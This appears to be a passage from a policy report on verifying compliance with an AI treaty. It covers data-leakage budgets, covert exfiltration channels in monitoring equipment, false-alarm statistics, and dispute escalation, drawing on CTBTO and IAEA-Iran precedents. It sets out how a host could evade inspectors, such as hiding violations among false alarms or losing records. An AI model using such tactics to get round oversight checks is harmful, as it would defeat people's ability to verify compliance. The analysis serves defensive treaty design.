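Zero-knowledge proofs would exceed any such budget. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes each, so 3,200 a day would give the inspectorate about 61 gigabytes daily. If the masking had a serious flaw, 17 days of proofs would be large enough to leak a one-terabyte model. A thief could also keep stolen proofs until somebody discovered a flaw. Checking the proofs on site would reduce what the inspectorate receives from each one to a single bit.

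### Risks the designs move elsewhere

Keeping records with the host makes the host a larger target. The host would have its weights and current prompts anyway, but the treaty would add old prompts and answers and an index for finding them. Customers, including foreign ones whose governments had no say in the treaty, would bear part of this risk.

The size of the archive would provide some protection. Under the gateway designers' deliberately wasteful assumptions, copying one year's 1,260 petabytes over a 100-gigabit link would take more than three years. But if better data management shrank the archive a thousandfold, the copy would take about 28 hours. A thief with the index could also find the defense ministry's prompts and copy only those. The host should therefore store the index separately and encrypt it under a different key.

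The monitoring equipment is a second new target. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest all parties use the same simple, published designs. The host could also oversee manufacturing, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for them to send data to the inspectorate, and for the inspectorate to trigger sabotage by contacting many of them at once.

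Random sampling is less useful to a host looking for bugged devices than to inspectors looking for false records. A host that wants to hide a large training run has to falsify many records, so a modest sample will probably include one. But a spy may need only one altered device in the right place. If one of 10,000 devices contains a bug and the host dismantles 100 at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the bug. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Fewer devices would be easier to check but would give less precise measurements.

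The host receives a copy of everything a tap sends, so an altered device would need a hidden channel, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line, to get its data out. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels in a data center below kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly 11 megabytes a day, which is enough for thousands of prompts and about 27,000 times the size of 3,200 yes-or-no verdicts.

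A strict leakage budget for verdicts would therefore achieve little if the surrounding equipment leaked at that rate. The evaluation room is small enough to shield much more heavily than the rest of the site. But the gateway also handles readable prompts, so it would need similar protection, and a large site might have many gateways.

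## What is lost when a finding is disputed

A strict limit on what leaves a site protects the host, but it leaves the inspectorate with little evidence if the host denies a violation. Suppose a treaty uses a trusted cluster, where the inspectorate runs the computers and the host controls what comes out. The cluster checks one record, turns on a red light and wipes its memory. The inspectorate then has only a hash, a time and the words "not compliant" to support its finding.

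The host answers that it had updated its software the night before, so the cluster reran the work with the wrong version and got a different result. The inspectorate cannot test this explanation without the record, which the host refuses to release because it contains a customer's secrets. Other states have to decide whether to punish the host based on evidence from a machine that its accuser built and operated. Without knowing what happened, the host's allies will probably accept its explanation and its rivals reject it.

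In an evaluation room, a guilty host could instead make its own cluster return a conflicting result, and the two sides would then argue about a missing verdict.

### How many alarms are real

Other states would have good reason to doubt a single red light. Suppose inspectors run 1,000 checks a day and 0.1% of them raise a false alarm. That is one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. Suppose also that one check in a million lands on a real violation, and that inspectors detect 90% of those. In a year of 365,000 checks, the expected number of real alarms is

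365,000 × 0.000001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33,

or about one every three years. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A host that blamed a fault every time would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If one checked record in 100 broke the rules, inspectors would see about nine real alarms a day and one false one. At one record in 1,000, the monthly total would rise from about 30 false alarms to 57 alarms, far more than chance would explain. An inspectorate could notice cheating on either scale by counting alarms. Counting would not reveal isolated violations among the false alarms, and even one violation could be serious if, for example, it gave someone help with a biological weapon.

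Repeating a check makes it much easier to tell real alarms from false ones, but only if the record still exists. A second team could rerun every record that raised an alarm, using separate equipment and software with the same error rates. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, false alarms would fall from 365 a year to 0.37, while real ones would fall only from 0.33 to 0.30. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would then be real. If the cluster wiped the only available copy after the first check, inspectors could not run the second, and the chance that an alarm was real would remain one in 1,100.

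### Telling a fault from cheating

The host's most convenient excuse is a random hardware error, but such errors are too rare to explain an alarm every day. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most 1 and 30 such memory errors, respectively, per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, if each check used 100 devices for an hour, 365,000 checks a year would produce only about one error. Most false alarms would have to come from other causes, such as software bugs, incomplete records or rules that the checking program misapplied. These are harder to rule out, because repeating the check with the same program will repeat the mistake.

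Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know its typical false alarms and their causes. Inspectors could use that knowledge only if they knew how a check had failed, so each red light could come with a short code. With 16 agreed codes, for causes such as "record does not match its hash" or "unknown software version", each alarm would reveal at most four extra bits, or about 183 bytes a year for 365 alarms. But a cheating host would also know the codes, and would try to make its violations trigger the most innocent-looking code.

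Frequent false alarms could also help a host hide cheating. Suppose the inspectorate can investigate only 50 of its 365 yearly alarms in depth and chooses them at random. A violation that inspectors happen to check then has a 90% chance of raising an alarm but only about a 12% chance of leading to an investigation. If the host kept careless records that caused ten times as many false alarms, the chance of an investigation would drop to 1.2%. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be more than 80 times the host's gain, up from about eight times.

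A treaty could limit this tactic by capping the number of unexplained alarms. An honest host that averaged 365 a year would exceed a limit of 400 in about 3% of years. The limit would prevent a host from multiplying its false alarms, but a host whose equipment worked better than expected could still hide a few real alarms under it.

### Convincing states that were not there

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors. Its member states can obtain the recordings and analyze them independently, so test-ban monitoring relies on open data rather than verdicts.

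In February 2026, a US under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, claimed that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. China denied it, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). On February 6, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs commentary *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

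On February 17, a US official said the alleged Chinese nuclear test had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. An organization that kept only verdicts could not have reported them. The events were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, and Floyd added that these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

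Outsiders could examine the claim too. JIIA notes that the coordinates Floyd gave are well over 100 kilometers from the test site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a search of several geological databases found no sign of a seismic event at the site itself. None of this proved whether China had tested a weapon, and a small enough explosion could have escaped the network. But other states could examine the signals the two governments were arguing about, so neither government had to rely on the monitoring organization's word.

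Seismic recordings can be shared openly because they contain few secrets. An AI inspectorate could not share prompts in the same way, but it could send every member state the signed hashes as they arrived. This would make it hard for a host to claim that the inspectorate had replaced them later. The drawback is that every member state would see how busy the site was.

The OPCW can get independent confirmation without making its evidence public. When its inspectors split a sample among outside laboratories, they also send control samples, whose contents they know, to test the laboratories' accuracy. In the Salisbury case in 2018, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that this substance came from a control sample it had prepared.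 Russia continued to reject the accusation, but it was now contradicting several laboratories as well as the British government.

A digital record is easier to share among laboratories than a soil sample because every copy is complete. That also means each laboratory would receive the whole secret, which no host would accept for military prompts. The closest substitute is the three clusters in an evaluation room, which check the record on site. But if the clusters erase their memory after the check, states that doubt the finding can have the work repeated only if the host has kept the record and agrees to submit it again.

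### Reanalyzing old data and noticing the unexpected

The recordings of the alleged Chinese test were more than five years old when the dispute began, but scientists could still apply new methods to them. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) compared waveforms, the detailed shapes of seismic signals, to search for signals that the original analysis might have missed. Kitov considered whether the event was too small for the network to detect, was missed by the CTBTO's analysts, or never happened.

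Inspectors cannot re-examine a finding in this way if they kept only the verdict. If they discovered after two years that a bug had made one of their tests pass everything, their 730,000 "compliant" verdicts would be worthless. They could fix the program, but they could not find out whether the host had taken advantage of the bug during those two years unless they had also kept the records, which would let them retest a random sample within days.

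The loss is greatest for violations that nobody anticipated. An information barrier discards everything except the answer to an agreed question, but inspectors often learn from details they weren't looking for. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how the agency, while studying commercial satellite images, noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The traffic proved nothing by itself, but it gave the agency a reason to ask to visit the complex. At an AI data center, inspectors reading the entry records might notice that staff from a weapons laboratory arrived before every unexplained rise in network traffic. A program that reported only whether anyone had brought in a forbidden device would not reveal this pattern.

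An inspectorate could reduce this loss by keeping the less sensitive kinds of raw data. One four-byte power reading per second from each of 100,000 chips would take up about 12.6 terabytes a year, less than half the capacity of a large hard drive. Such an archive would expose little beyond the host's training schedule, but it would only help inspectors investigate hidden training, not banned uses.

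### The recordings that Iran kept

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows what can happen when monitoring data exist but inspectors cannot see them. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary inspection agreement required. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step in 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether on February 23, 2021.

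The two sides did reach a temporary arrangement under which the IAEA's cameras and other devices would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, where the agency could not view them. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that the recordings were kept so that, if Iran returned to the agreement, the agency could reconstruct what had happened. Crisis Group reported that Iran's envoy said Iran would hand over the memory cards only then. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would depend on a host's cooperation in much the same way if the host kept the archive.

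The recordings soon had gaps. The equipment needed servicing every three months, and by September 2021 Iran had let that deadline pass, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, also damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, under an arrangement that let its security officials examine a sample camera first. The agency could not rule out production at the workshop in the meantime.

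On June 8, 2022, Iran told the agency to remove the additional equipment. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and left them under seal at the sites. The agency estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if monitoring resumed within three to four weeks, but monitoring did not resume.

That November, the IAEA said that access to the recordings would no longer be enough. To reconstruct the period they covered, it would also have to compare them with Iran's declarations and other records and carry out additional inspections. It had no recordings for the months after June 2022 and could not rule out that activity had changed significantly. In May 2025, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it had permanently lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.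 One result, according to Reuters, was that inspectors who watched trucks bring advanced centrifuges into the underground plant at Fordow had no idea where the machines had come from.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Satellite images showed damage at the Tehran Research Center and at a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, according to a September 2025 IAEA report. In 2022 inspectors had left sealed recordings at the Tehran site and at two workshops in Isfahan, and it is unclear whether the recordings survived.

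The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By June the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Its last estimate, from just before the 2025 attacks, included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first attacks began. Inspectors did return to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September 2026.

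The dispute was still going on in November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the disruption would mean "reversing cause and effect", according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's refusal is consistent both with hiding something and with fearing another attack. The recordings end three years before the first attack, so they cannot settle the question.

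Under an AI treaty, any gap would have to be much shorter. At full capacity, the 10,000-chip site from the discussion of enclaves could reach the training threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. If inspectors could not monitor such a site for even a weekend, they could no longer show from their own data that it had stayed below the limit.

### Treating a missing record as a violation

Baker and colleagues suggest that, as in nuclear non-proliferation, an inspectorate could presume a violation if a host refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could also make refusal itself a breach. This has a major advantage in a dispute, because other states can see without trusting any secret measurement that a host has refused an inspection or failed to produce a record.

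On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board similarly found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material breached its inspection agreement. It found separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. These findings made Iran responsible for the missing information but did not provide it.

Choosing the right penalty for a lost record is also hard. A guilty host will delete the record if the penalty for losing it is lighter than the penalty for a proven violation. But if the two penalties are equal, an honest host could face severe sanctions because of a failed disk.

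Backup copies make accidental losses less likely. Suppose 1% of drives fail each year and nobody replaces them. With one copy of each record, about ten of every 1,000 challenges would involve a missing record by the end of the year. Two copies on separate drives would reduce that to about one in 10,000, or 37 a year, and three copies to about one in a million, or one every three years. A treaty that required three copies could reasonably treat a missing record as deliberate. But under the hashing gateway designers' wasteful assumptions, each additional copy of a year's records would cost about €22.5 million in drives and give thieves another archive to attack.

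A fire or an armed attack could destroy every copy at once. A host might also stage one, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

### Escalating an investigation

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What the inspectorate or other states would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Take the alarm to a permanent commission of experts from both sides | The host may give an explanation that nobody can check |
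| Focus the investigation | Run more checks and interviews at the suspicious site | A single violation may leave nothing more to find |
| Inspect more intrusively | Release more detailed results and let more people examine the evidence | It needs the host's cooperation and exposes secrets |
| Pause the work | Demand that the host turn off some or all of its AI chips | It is expensive and doesn't reveal what happened |
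| Apply a partial penalty | Impose part of the penalty, or the full penalty with some probability | It punishes honest hosts for false alarms |

A focused investigation works well if the alarm came from a repeated violation. Suppose one record in 10,000 at the site breaks the rules, and inspectors run 30,000 extra checks, repeating any that raise an alarm. They would have about a 91% chance of confirming at least one violation, and would expect only 0.03 false alarms to survive the second check. If the violation happened only once, the same effort would almost certainly find nothing, and the host could present that result as proof of its innocence.

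Pauses are suitable only for extreme cases. Turning off 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. An inspectorate with one false alarm a day could not respond to each one with a pause.

Partial penalties are meant for a host that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. But if every alarm brought 0.1% of the full penalty, an honest host with 365 false alarms a year would incur more than a third of the full penalty each year. A treaty could instead penalize only alarms that survive a second, independent check. If each of those brought 10% of the full penalty, an honest host's average yearly penalty would fall to less than 4% of the full penalty. The inspectorate would still need the original records for the second check.

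### Agreeing in advance to disclose more

Cankaya leaves open the details of a step-by-step disclosure procedure, but the dispute over the software update suggests how one could begin. The host would first reveal only which software version it had used, and the cluster would rerun the record with that version. If the answers matched, the host's explanation would be correct, and nobody outside would have seen the prompt. The host would have to commit to its version history beforehand, so that it couldn't keep proposing versions until one matched.

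Somebody would have to read the text to settle a dispute over whether a use was forbidden, because technical details would not be enough. Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with the host's own employees and widening the group if necessary, possibly until inspectors examine the host's code directly. Using only the host's employees would best protect its secrets but would be least convincing to other states. A panel from neutral countries would be more credible, but its members would return home with what they had learned.

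Panel members might also be offered money for the information they see. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. Iran demanded that nobody disclose or misuse such information. A host that expected similar rewards could cite them as a reason for refusing to let a panel read its records.

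An inspectorate could also abuse the procedure. If an alarm entitles it to more information, it can program its trusted cluster to raise one whenever a record mentions something it wants to know. Opening a 20-kilobyte record after each of 365 alarms would release 7.3 megabytes a year, about 160 times as much as 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day. The treaty could therefore allow full disclosure only after a second check, run on equipment the inspectorate does not control. At the error rates assumed above, fewer than one alarm a year would lead to full disclosure.

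An advance agreement also lasts only as long as the host is willing to keep it. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections after the attacks. Iran declared the agreement terminated ten weeks later, on the day the agency's board adopted a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium.

### Preserving the evidence until the dispute ends

A cheaper safeguard is to forbid the host from deleting anything related to an alarm until both sides agree the matter is closed. At the 100,000-chip site, an hour of all recorded traffic would fill only about 144 terabytes, which fits on six large hard drives. The host would also have to keep the model's weights and the software needed to rerun the work. Both sides could seal the drives, and hashes would show whether anyone had changed their contents.

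Sealing the drives would protect a record from routine deletion while negotiators argued. It would not help if the violation behind the alarm had happened a month earlier and the host had already deleted the records from that time. A host could also keep the drives sealed indefinitely by never agreeing to close the dispute, so the treaty would need a deadline for examining them in an evaluation room. Even then, the host could deny access, as Iran did.

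Giving a key share to a neutral party could remove this veto, but only if an encrypted copy of the disputed records was stored abroad, which Cankaya's design rules out. A small state acting as the neutral party might also refuse to use its share if the host threatened to cut off trade, and a host facing an unfavorable result could accuse that state of taking sides. Even if joint signatures kept the host from calling the records forgeries, it could still dispute their meaning, as governments did with the seismic signals from 2020.

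If the IAEA had held encrypted copies of Iran's recordings abroad, with a neutral state holding a share of the key, it could have watched them without Iran's permission, even after the attacks. It would have learned much more about February 2021 to June 2022, but nothing about the three years after the cameras came down. But Iran might have rejected this arrangement from the start, since it let the cameras keep recording only on the condition that the agency could not see the footage. The IAEA would then have had no recordings of those 16 months.
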